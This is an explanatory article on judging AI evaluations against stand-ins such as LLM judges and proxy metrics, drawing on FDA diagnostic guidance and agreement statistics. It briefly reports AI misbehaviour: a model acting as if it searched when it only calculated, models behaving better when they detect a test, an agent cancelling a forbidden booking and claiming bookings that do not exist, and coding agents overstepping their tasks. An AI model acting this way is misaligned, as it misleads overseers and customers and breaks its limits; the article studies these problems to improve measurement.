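# Proxy Agreement Measures in AI Evaluation: When a Stand-in Misleads About Deployed Behaviour

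## What a production comparator is and why evaluators often lack one

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it inputs, grades what it does and reports a result. People mostly want that result as evidence of how the system will behave once customers, patients or programmers are using it. Checking this requires a measurement from real use, which evaluators often don't have. They instead compare their results with something they do have, such as old conversations or another model's verdicts, and report how closely the two agree.

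Suppose a company is about to release a support assistant, built on a large language model (LLM), that answers customers' questions about orders and returns. The company wants to know how often the assistant will promise refunds it is not allowed to give. After release, a review team will read the assistant's conversations and flag those that contain such a promise. The reviewers would flag 20 out of 1,000 conversations. Before release, the company has neither customer conversations with the assistant nor a review team. It has test conversations that its engineers wrote, and an LLM judge, which is a second language model instructed to read a transcript and answer "flag" or "pass".

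A grader is any automatic procedure that labels a system's output, such as an LLM judge or a suite of software tests that passes or fails a piece of code. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the behaviour of interest occurs, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A false positive is a conversation that the judge flags and the reviewers would pass, and a false negative is one that the judge passes and the reviewers would flag. Because 980 conversations could produce a false positive and only 20 could produce a false negative, even a low rate of false positives can make the judge's count much too high. A judge that correctly flagged 15 of the 20 bad conversations and wrongly flagged 30 of the other 980 would report 45, more than double the true number.

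Even the reviewers' figure is uncertain, because another 1,000 conversations would probably not contain exactly 20 bad ones. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 20 in 1,000 it runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and for 200 in 10,000 from about 1.7% to 2.3%. The narrower range can be falsely reassuring. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains that such intervals account only for chance in which subjects entered the study. Adding subjects does not reduce bias, meaning error that pushes an estimate consistently up or down. If a judge misreads the refund policy, having it score 10,000 conversations instead of 1,000 will not correct the error.

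In this example, the review team's decisions are the production comparator, a working label for whatever would show in real use whether an evaluation result holds. The judge is a stand-in, which an evaluator compares against when the production comparator is unavailable. A proxy agreement measure is a figure for agreement with a stand-in that someone offers as evidence about the production comparator.

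### Kinds of production comparator

Sometimes the comparator is a live behaviour rate, meaning how often the released system does the thing in question. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured such rates in ChatGPT traffic for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. One misbehaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The released GPT-5.4 did this 35.2 times per 100,000 turns of conversation. This rate also depends on graders, because the researchers used LLM graders to detect the behaviour in live conversations. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and anything with a file attached.

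The refund example uses a human acceptance decision, made by people with the authority to accept or reject the work. Maintainers of a software project make the same kind of decision when they accept or reject a proposed code change. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority expects businesses to arrange checks of this sort. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives refund handling as one example, in which someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the exchanges and check in particular that decisions reflect the customer's actual request, the time limits and the amounts due.

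A measured outcome is something that happens in the world afterwards, such as a patient's recovery, and it can differ from expert opinion of the work. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a study in which clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but treatment failure within 14 days showed no statistically significant difference. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many conditions in primary care clear up on their own, so even a real improvement in reasoning may barely change patient outcomes. An evaluation that correctly predicted the better decisions would have been a poor guide to the recoveries. The company with the support assistant has a similar choice between counting the promises reviewers flag and counting the money it wrongly pays out.

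The remaining kind is a reference deployment, a copy of the system running exactly as users get it. Evaluators need one because the system they test sometimes differs from the one in use. In March and April 2026, Anthropic shipped three changes that made Claude Code, its programming agent, worse for some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations at first reproduced the problems users reported. One fault discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. An internal server experiment and an unrelated display change made that fault hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build.

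Outside evaluators face a related problem. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on shared evaluation methods, warns that a model may be degraded by reduced numerical precision, software bugs or a provider's settings. It advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps.

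### Why the comparator is missing

The most obvious reason evaluators often lack a production comparator is that a company evaluates a system to decide whether to release it, and the live rate exists only after release. Williams and colleagues worked around this by having the new model answer old conversations, but the result was a forecast that they could check only after the model was released.

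Live data, where they exist, are usually private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that developers can sample their own users' conversations, but academics, safety organisations and independent researchers generally cannot. The firm that sells a widely used model therefore tends to hold the best evidence about it.

Some outcomes arrive too late to use in an evaluation. An AI system that recommends investments gives its reasons at once, but the returns that would show whether it was right may take months or years to arrive, and they are noisy. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) give the example of an investment thesis that looks wrong for two quarters and proves right over five years. They argue that expert judgment can't replace the returns, because an expert who reads the rationale today hasn't seen them either.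 They treat a panel of experts as another instrument that needs testing.

Labels also cost money, and a low base rate multiplies the cost because the review team must read 50 conversations, on average, to find one bad one. Rarer behaviour soon requires more reading than any team could do. Sheahan and Carroll, who used an LLM judge for grading, calculate that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of something that happens in roughly 0.003% of them. Live experiments, which give different users different versions, avoid this reading, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* observes that they take days or weeks and can test only changes that the company has already deployed. Many firms have little to spend on any of this. In a survey of 27 AI product companies reported in *AlphaEval* (2026), 70.4% left testing to developers as a side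 task, 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and about 63% had low confidence that their model updates improved the product.

The company could release the assistant to a few thousand customers and count its failures, but the test would then cause the damage it was meant to measure. The CMA holds a business responsible for its AI agent just as for an employee, and a breach of consumer law can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a case close to the running example, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days after his flight. The airline refused the claim, and a Canadian tribunal found it liable for the chatbot's wrong information. The risk is greater with agents that act on live systems. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model could leak sensitive information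 or make damaging changes during the evaluation meant to forecast such harms.

Finally, there may be no agreed standard to compare with. In medicine, a reference standard is the best available method of establishing the true status of a case, and the FDA acknowledges that the profession sometimes has no consensus on one. In that situation, it advises constructing a standard if possible, for example through an expert panel, and otherwise reporting agreement with another method without making any claim about correctness. Customer service has the same difficulty. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people independently labelled 120 support conversations with the company policy in front of them. They agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with the policy.

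### The four parts of an agreement claim

Suppose the company announces that its judge agreed with another model on 96% of 500 test conversations. That percentage depends on a rule for what counts as a match, which the announcement leaves out. The company needs to know whether the judge would agree with the review team on live conversations, using the reviewers' own rule for a match and a statistic that reflects how much a missed promise matters. The comparator, the cases, the matching rule and the statistic can each differ from what production requires, even when the other three do not.

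Im's study shows how verdicts can change when an LLM judge replaces a benchmark's answer key. It used tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent deals with simulated airline and retail customers and can alter a database. The benchmark stores the correct final state of the database for each task. A deployed service has no such answer key, so companies use an LLM judge instead and commonly treat the two as interchangeable. Im scored 2,160 conversations both ways, and the verdicts matched on 56.2%. In one conversation, a customer asked for a cancellation that the policy forbade, and the agent cancelled the reservation anyway. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed it, but the benchmark failed it because the database was wrong. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript from the outcome because an agent can write that a flight is booked when no reservation exists.

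Differences between test cases and production cases are harder to notice. The engineers' test customers state one request in clear sentences, while real customers may bring up an old order halfway through or paste in somebody else's email. Models can often tell the difference. When Williams and colleagues asked a detector model whether transcripts came from real use or from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. It relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would with a customer, and then the 500 test conversations are weak evidence of how it will behave in the next 500 live ones.

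Measured agreement depends on the rule for what counts as a match. If an assistant promises a refund in its third message and withdraws the promise in its fifth, a judge that looks for any improper promise will flag the conversation, but reviewers who care about where the customer was left will pass it. Im's two annotators faced this question and agreed to judge compliance by the final state, ignoring missteps that the agent had corrected. When they relabelled the same conversations, their agreement on policy compliance rose from 65.0% to 74.2%. Part of the rise was due to chance, since both now answered "compliant" more often and so were more likely to match.

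A judge that passed every conversation without reading it would agree with the review team on 980 of 1,000 (98%) and find none of the 20 that the team failed. Im found a milder version of this problem in real data. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the study's four automatic evaluators matched the human labels on policy compliance between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time, while a rule that always answered "compliant" scored 68.8%. The sample is small and the intervals around these figures overlap widely, so the evaluators may not have been worse than that rule, but the data don't show that they were better.

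### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if that answer concerns the thing of interest. NAAIMES divides validity further. An evaluation has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure, which here is unauthorised refund promises and not, say, a generous tone. It has external validity if its results carry over from test conditions to real ones.

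Reliability is much easier to report of the two because it requires no comparator. The company runs the judge twice and counts how often the verdicts match. Im's judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of conversations, but it also passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. In the 120 conversations with human labels, the annotators confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it. The judge passed all 11, and giving it the policy document made no difference. Running the judge more times would have repeated the mistake.

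Other judges show the same pattern. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but both also favoured answers based on their position. High self-agreement doesn't rule out this bias, because a judge that always chose the answer in the same position would score 1. When every pair is shown in both orders, a fair judge should pick each position half the time, and these two missed that mark by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

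Agreement among several judges is a better sign than one judge's agreement with itself, but it has the same weakness when the judges share a preference. Chang and colleagues had three models from different companies score investment rationales. The models' average agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well above the threshold the researchers had set in advance for publishing a result. Yet the panel marked down correct but deliberately brief rationales by 2.81 points on a five-level scale, so it was consistently rewarding length, at least in part.

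Comparing a judge with human labels on a representative sample goes further than either check, and NAAIMES recommends it for any automatic scoring. But this comparison can also make a judge look better than it is. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that, under its definitions, reliability and validity place no limit on each other. It also reports that graders blind to the property in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets used to validate judges. If the company checked its judge against labelled refund conversations, it would need to know how many of the labels a grader could get right without looking for a refund promise.

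## How evaluators choose a stand-in

The FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, faced the lack of a reliable comparator well before LLM judges existed. Manufacturers often compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that is itself sometimes wrong, and it is tempting to present their agreement as accuracy. The agency's 2007 guidance ranks the options for what to compare a new test with. The guidance is non-binding and concerns tests for disease, but it covers tests that return a positive or negative result. An LLM judge that answers "flag" or "pass" produces the same kind of data.

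### The FDA's order of preference

The first choice is to apply the reference standard to every case. For the support assistant, the company would set up the review team early and have it read every test conversation the judge has scored. The company can then compute the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly bad conversations it flags, and its specificity, the share of acceptable ones it passes. The judge described earlier has a sensitivity of 75% (15 of 20) and a specificity of about 97% (950 of 980).

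If reading everything is impractical, the FDA advises using the reference standard on some of the cases and adjusting the result. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 conversations and flags 450. The reviewers read all 450 and find 150 bad ones, then read a random tenth of the 9,550 that the judge passed and find 5 more. Those 5 represent about 50 in the full set, so the judge caught about 150 of 200 bad conversations, or 75%. Without the adjustment, it would appear to have caught 150 of 155, or 97%. The FDA calls this error verification bias. The corrected figure is still rough because it depends heavily on five conversations.

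The guidance also allows experts to check every case where two methods disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, did this with two LLM judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, which gave the same verdict on 91.6% of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements without seeing either verdict. Disagreements made up half of this sample but only 8.4% of all answers, so the study weighted each group by its share of the 3,000 answers. With this weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the researcher on 91.4% of answers, and the study's figures imply that the result would have been about 77% without it.

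Where no reference standard exists, the next choice is to have experts construct one. The company may need to do this, because some readers would take "we'll make sure you get your money back" as a promise and others as a courtesy. Its refunds manager and a lawyer could write rules for such phrases and apply them to the test conversations. They should do both without seeing the judge's verdicts, and ideally write the rules before anyone collects the conversations. If they settled doubtful phrases by checking what the judge had flagged, the new standard would include some of the judge's mistakes and inflate the judge's score.

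If the company can't construct a standard either, it can report only agreement. It might compare its judge with another vendor's model and report what share of the conversations flagged by that model the judge also flags, and what share of those passed by that model it also passes. The FDA calls these figures positive and negative percent agreement. It advises against calling them sensitivity and specificity, because the other model's verdict doesn't establish whether a conversation contains an improper promise.

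### Why agreement does not show which method is right

In an FDA worked example with 220 patients, a new test and an older one agree on 211, or 95.9%. A reference standard shows that both tests are wrong about 7 of those 211 patients, including 6 who have the disease but test negative on both. Of the 9 patients on whom the tests disagree, the new test is right about 8. Without the reference standard, the manufacturer would have known only how often the tests agreed, and anyone who took the older test as the truth would have counted all 9 disagreements as errors by the new one.

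Poor agreement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the company's judge flags 45 conversations in 1,000 and the other vendor's model flags 20, with 15 on both lists. The judge may have raised 30 false alarms, or the other model may have missed 30 improper promises. Both explanations produce the same counts, and the FDA says there is "no statistical solution" to telling them apart. Somebody has to read the conversations. Reading only the 35 disputed ones, a practice called discrepant resolution, would miss any errors that both models made.

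Some statistical models can estimate accuracy without a reference standard, but they depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates.

Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, points out that high agreement with an established device is meaningful only if that device is already known to perform acceptably. The same applies when one model agrees with another vendor's model about refund conversations. If the other vendor's model has previously matched human reviewers on similar conversations, the agreement is some evidence that the first model would match them too. If nobody has tested either model, they may agree because both misunderstand the refund policy.

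### Which part the stand-in replaces

The FDA's order concerns a cheaper method used in place of the reference standard. AI evaluators may also lack real cases, the eventual outcome, or the system that users get. The check they need depends on what they lack.

| Part replaced | What production would supply | Possible stand-in | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Customers' conversations with the new assistant | Old, public or invented conversations | Do these include the hard cases that customers will bring, in realistic proportions? |
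| Judge | The review team | An LLM judge or hired raters | Does it reach the reviewers' verdicts on the same conversations, including the rare bad ones? |
| Outcome | Customers who stay for six months | Complaints in the first week | When past changes moved this number, did the outcome move the same way? |
| Reference system | The assistant exactly as customers get it | A test build, an older version or another model | Do the two systems fail on the same cases? |

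The question about cases mentions hard ones because evaluators tend to leave them out. The FDA describes studies that include only very healthy people and people with severe disease, which make a test look better than it is because the patients in between are usually the hardest to diagnose. The company would make the same mistake if its test set held only blunt refund demands and chats about delivery times, and no conversations in which an agent half-promises something.

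An LLM judge's measured agreement with humans can depend on which humans the evaluator compares it with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with the ratings of two human panels. The correlation (where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, depending on which quality of the summaries was rated. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with the average of the others', so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings varied with the article and showed no significant difference between the systems that had written the summaries, which makes them a poor basis for choosing a system. The study covers one dataset and doesn't establish which panel was right. The panels also followed different procedures, as the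 experts rated a second time after seeing each other's scores.

A judge can also agree well overall but do poorly at the task the evaluator needs it for. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) looked at judges that pick the best of several answers to one prompt. One judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, yet its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have. Differences between prompts had inflated the correlation, because an easy prompt raises the scores of all its answers, which doesn't help identify the best one.

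The FDA recommends that the reference system be the final version of a device, tested under its final instructions. If a company instead uses its previous assistant as the reference, every old fault that the new assistant corrects will count as a disagreement.

A stand-in can replace both the cases and the reviewers, as when an LLM judge reads the engineers' conversations. Even if the judge agreed perfectly with the reviewers on those conversations, evaluators still wouldn't know whether the conversations represent the cases they replaced.

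### Choosing by past record

When an outcome takes a long time to observe, evaluators need a record of past changes for which they know both the early measurement and the eventual outcome. Large technology companies have such records because they run many randomised live experiments (A/B tests). *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for using these records to choose an early measurement, or proxy, for a new experiment.

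A good proxy must meet two requirements that often conflict. A change's true effect on the proxy must track its true effect on the long-term outcome, and the experiment must be able to measure the proxy with little noise. Suppose a company wants to know whether a change to its assistant keeps customers for six months. Repeat complaints in the first week might track retention closely but be so rare that a small experiment can't distinguish a real effect from chance. Conversation length is easy to measure precisely but may have less to do with whether customers stay.

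Tripuraneni and colleagues define proxy quality as the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome. It works out as:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation across experiments between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome. Noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured proxy effect within one experiment, and signal is the variance of the true proxy effect across experiments.

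Noise falls in proportion to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose repeat complaints have an r of 0.9 and eight times as much noise as signal, while conversation length has an r of 0.5 and equal amounts of noise and signal. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.35, so conversation length is the better choice. With sixteen times as many users, the qualities become 0.73 and 0.49, and repeat complaints are clearly better.

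The method usually combines several proxies, weighted to give the highest quality for an experiment of the planned size. Estimating r is difficult because unusually active users can raise both the proxy and the outcome even when the change under test has no effect. For many proxies in the researchers' data, the chance errors in the proxy and the outcome had a correlation of about 0.6, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the true effects from this shared noise.

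They tried the method on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three proxies specialists had picked. They set the weights on three quarters of the tests and scored them on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter they held out. To calculate the proxy score in the table below, they took the number of tests in which the proxy and the outcome both changed significantly in the same direction, subtracted the number in which both changed significantly in opposite directions, and divided the result by the number of tests with a significant change in the outcome.

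| Proxy | Share of tests with a significant change in the proxy | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 18.1% | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 18.2% | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| First proxy alone | 6.2% | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Second proxy alone | 36.8% | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Third proxy alone | 16.6% | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new combination did best on both scores, though its lead over the earlier method was small. For larger planned experiments, the new method shifted weight from less noisy proxies to noisier ones that tracked the outcome better. Even the best quality, 0.302, is modest. Under the researchers' assumptions, the measured proxy and the true long-term effect would have the same sign in about 60% of experiments, compared with 50% by chance. That figure includes experiments with effects close to zero, where getting the direction wrong matters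 little.

Sometimes an experiment measures the true outcome, but too noisily to rely on. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) combined the proxy and the outcome in 15 Netflix experiments, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. Below about 2 million users per group, the best blend used clicks alone. At 5 million it gave clicks 52% of the weight, and at 25 million it gave plays about 90%. In Chou's simulations, relying on an imperfect proxy alone led to more false positives as experiments grew, because a large experiment can detect real changes in the proxy even when the outcome doesn't change.

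A proxy's past record is useful only if the new experiment resembles the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all the experiments come from the same population, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives more detailed conditions: users and early measurements must be comparable, the early measurement must still predict the outcome in the same way, and the changes under test must be similar. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who generally agreed that proxies work well only within one class of experiment. One participant described how a team could make a proxy unreliable by trying to raise it directly. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, sending everyone a notification every seven days will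 raise day 7 activity without necessarily affecting day 60 activity.

The same experts thought that elaborate proxies often do no better than the simplest one, an early measurement of the outcome itself. They cited an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. They also thought that nobody can validate a proxy without running at least some long experiments, and the company with the support assistant has run none. Records from its earlier scripted chatbot would be a weak substitute, because customers may react quite differently to an assistant that composes its own replies.

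### Choosing by convenience or by the best score

Many evaluators use whatever stand-in is at hand. It may be a good one, but its convenience is not evidence of that. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs to label text for social science. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 disregarded validation.

Trying several judges and keeping the one with the highest agreement inflates the figure that the evaluator reports. Suppose the company writes 20 prompts for its judge, each of which would agree with the reviewers 90% of the time in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 labelled conversations. By luck, some will score above 90% on these conversations and some below. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 95% on average. The company would report 95% agreement but get 90%, with twice as many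 errors as it expected. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges, and with that many candidates the best would average about 96%. Real judges tend to make errors on the same conversations, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

Proxies for outcomes have the same problem, and it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong proxy as well as overstate its score. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) considered a firm that uses a proxy to pick the winning version in each past experiment, then adds up how much those winners improved the long-term outcome. If both steps use the same users, a proxy that shares the outcome's noise scores too high because it tends to pick versions that did well by chance, and a bad proxy can beat a good one. Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help. They recommend splitting the users in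 each experiment, picking the winner with one part and measuring its gain with the other. In 123 Netflix tests, one launch rule looked far better than another before this correction, and the two looked comparable after it.

Choosing the cases after seeing the labels causes a similar bias. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) calls it "double dipping" when researchers use the same human ratings both to select items that people agree on and to measure agreement on those items. Researchers can avoid this bias by using separate groups of raters for the two steps.

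Fresh labels remove the effect of luck, but they don't correct a faulty labelling method. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examined tasks in which more than one answer can be reasonable, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. Evaluators usually make raters choose one answer. On a toxicity task, the judge that agreed best with these forced choices was 30% less consistent with human decisions than the judge that ranked first when raters could mark every reasonable answer. The forced-choice ranking had placed the second judge seventh of eight.

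The danger is greater when the evaluator hopes for a particular result. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses on text labelled by 18 models. In 94.4% of the cases where the true labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. The researchers recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. If the company compares 20 prompts, it can choose the best one on one set of labelled conversations and publish that prompt's agreement on a second, held-out set.

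## What the agreement statistics count

Suppose the company is choosing between two judges, A and B, and runs both on 1,000 held-out conversations that the review team has also read. The reviewers flag 20 conversations. Judge A also flags 20, but only 5 of those were flagged by the reviewers. Judge B flags 40, including 15 of the reviewers' 20. For each judge, every conversation falls into one of four groups: flagged by both the judge and the reviewers, by the judge only, by the reviewers only, or by neither. The statistics for yes-or-no labels combine the sizes of these groups in different ways.

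| Group | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| a: judge and reviewers both flag | 5 | 15 |
| b: only the judge flags | 15 | 25 |
| c: only the reviewers flag | 15 | 5 |
| d: judge and reviewers both pass | 965 | 955 |

### Overall, positive and negative agreement

Overall percent agreement is the share of all conversations on which the two labels match:

overall agreement = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

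Both judges score 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. This figure counts all matches alike, and nearly all of them are conversations that nobody flagged, so the judge that passes everything scores higher, at 98%.

Positive and negative percent agreement treat the reviewers' flags and passes separately:

positive agreement = a / (a + c)

negative agreement = d / (b + d)

Judge A has a positive agreement of 25% (5 of 20) and a negative agreement of 98.5% (965 of 980), while judge B has 75% (15 of 20) and 97.4% (955 of 980). B finds three times as many of the bad conversations but raises ten more false alarms. Both figures are needed, since a judge that flagged every conversation would have a positive agreement of 100%.

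In a similar example from the FDA, two new tests each agree with an older one on 552 of 572 patients (96.5%), but their positive agreement is 67.8% and 97.6%. The agency discourages reporting overall agreement on its own and recommends giving fractions beside percentages. The fraction is useful for judge B because 15 out of 20 has a wide 95% confidence interval, about 53% to 89%, however many acceptable conversations the test set contains.

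Positive agreement depends on whose flags go in the denominator. Judge B flags 75% of the conversations the reviewers flag, but the reviewers flag only 15 of B's 40, or 37.5%. A reader told that B and the reviewers "agree on 75% of flags" can't tell whose flags were used, so the FDA asks for the calculation to be stated. The company needs both numbers because, if staff read only the conversations B flags, they will read 25 acceptable ones to find 15 bad ones and will miss 5 other bad ones.

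Positive agreement also changes with the base rate if the comparator makes mistakes. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, 23% have the disease, and the new test has a positive agreement of 90.9% with the older test. The agency then quadruples the number of healthy patients, which cuts the share with the disease to 7%, without changing how either test performs on sick or healthy patients. Positive agreement falls to 76.8% because a larger share of the older test's positives are now false alarms that the new test doesn't repeat. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%. If the company compares its judge with another vendor's model on a test set full of refund disputes, it may see much lower positive agreement in live traffic, even if neither model has changed.

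### Cohen's kappa and rare labels

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judge A and the reviewers each flag 2% of conversations. If they did so independently, both would flag 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02) and both would pass 96.04% (0.98 × 0.98), so chance agreement is 96.08%. Kappa is (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23. Judge B flags 4%, which lowers chance agreement to 94.16% and gives a kappa of about 0.49. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0, even though it would agree with the reviewers on 98% of conversations.

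The same formula, rearranged, shows why kappa falls when one label is rare:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreements / disagreements expected by chance)

Judge A disagrees with the reviewers on 30 conversations, and chance alone would produce about 39 disagreements. If half the conversations were bad and the judge flagged half, chance would produce 500 disagreements, and the same 30 disagreements would give a kappa of 0.94.

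Some published kappas are zero or negative. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for actions that went beyond their task, and used an LLM judge to detect some of them. To check candidate judges, three people labelled 200 runs, and the majority decided each label. The table gives each judge's raw agreement with the human labels, then its kappa.

| Misbehaviour | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
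|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too few or too many files | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| Not doing the requested task | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| Altering the environment needlessly | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Using excessive resources | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the negative values largely to rare labels, an effect that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990 as high agreement with low kappa. In some task categories, few runs altered the environment or used excessive resources, so chance agreement was close to 100% and a handful of disagreements pushed kappa below zero. The objection that kappa makes good judges look bad in such cases has some merit. If half the conversations in the test set were bad, and judge B still missed a quarter of the bad ones and flagged 2.6% of the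 acceptable ones, its kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.72. Kappas from data with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

But raw agreement can be high even when a judge misses every positive. Kappa is negative exactly when a × d is smaller than b × c, where a counts the runs that both the judge and the annotators flagged, d counts the runs that neither flagged, and b and c count the two kinds of disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a negative kappa for environment violations and 98% agreement on 200 runs. That leaves four disagreements, so b × c can be at most 4. Since d is close to 200, even one violation flagged by both would make a × d far larger. If both figures describe the same 200 runs, the judge found none of the environment violations that the annotators found, and a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them at least as often. The same reasoning applies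 to Gemini-3-Flash, the researchers' main judge. The four disagreements also imply that the annotators found at most three such violations, too few to show whether any judge can detect them.

Rarity does not explain the top row either. All three judges were compared with the same human labels there, and Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85. Its agreement rate and kappa imply that the less common label covered roughly one run in seven, so a judge that always gave the more common label would have agreed with the humans about 86% of the time. The other two judges agreed 85% of the time, so their near-zero kappas describe their performance fairly.

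The FDA lists kappa as one of the overall measures that can mislead on their own, partly because it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. If the reviewers had flagged 40 conversations and a judge 20, with 15 in common, kappa would still be 0.49, but positive agreement would be 37.5% instead of 75%. Publishing the four counts lets a reader calculate all of these statistics.

### Correlation and average error

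Some judges give scores instead of flags. Suppose the reviewers and a judge each rate five of the assistant's replies for helpfulness on a scale of 0 to 10.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x for the judge's scores, y for the reviewers', and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is:

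r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The judge always scores 2 points too low, yet r is exactly 1 because the formula subtracts each rater's average before comparing scores, which removes any constant offset. If the company accepts only replies that score 7 or more, the reviewers would accept three of the five and the judge would accept one.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same formula to the scores' ranks. It is also 1 here, and it ignores the size of the gaps between scores as well as the offset. If the judge had given 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, its rank correlation with the reviewers would still be 1, but Pearson's r would fall to 0.85.

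Mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the two scores, does register the offset:

mean absolute error = Σ|x − y| / n

The mean absolute difference is 2 in this example. It would also be 2 if the judge were 2 points too harsh on some replies and 2 points too generous on the rest, but that would call for a different remedy. Averaging the differences with their plus and minus signs distinguishes the two cases.

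Such harshness can matter in practice. *Judge's Verdict* describes a judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale of 0 to 1, and whose scores have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 54 judges in that study, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human raters, but only 27 of those 36 also had kappas within or above the range the researchers set for human raters.

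### Errors in a rate or a trend

A company that only wants to know how often the assistant makes improper promises can compare two rates without matching individual conversations. Symmetric multiplicative error divides the larger rate by the smaller:

symmetric multiplicative error = larger rate / smaller rate

A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of either half or double the true rate scores 2. Percentage error would be 50% for the underestimate and 100% for the overestimate.

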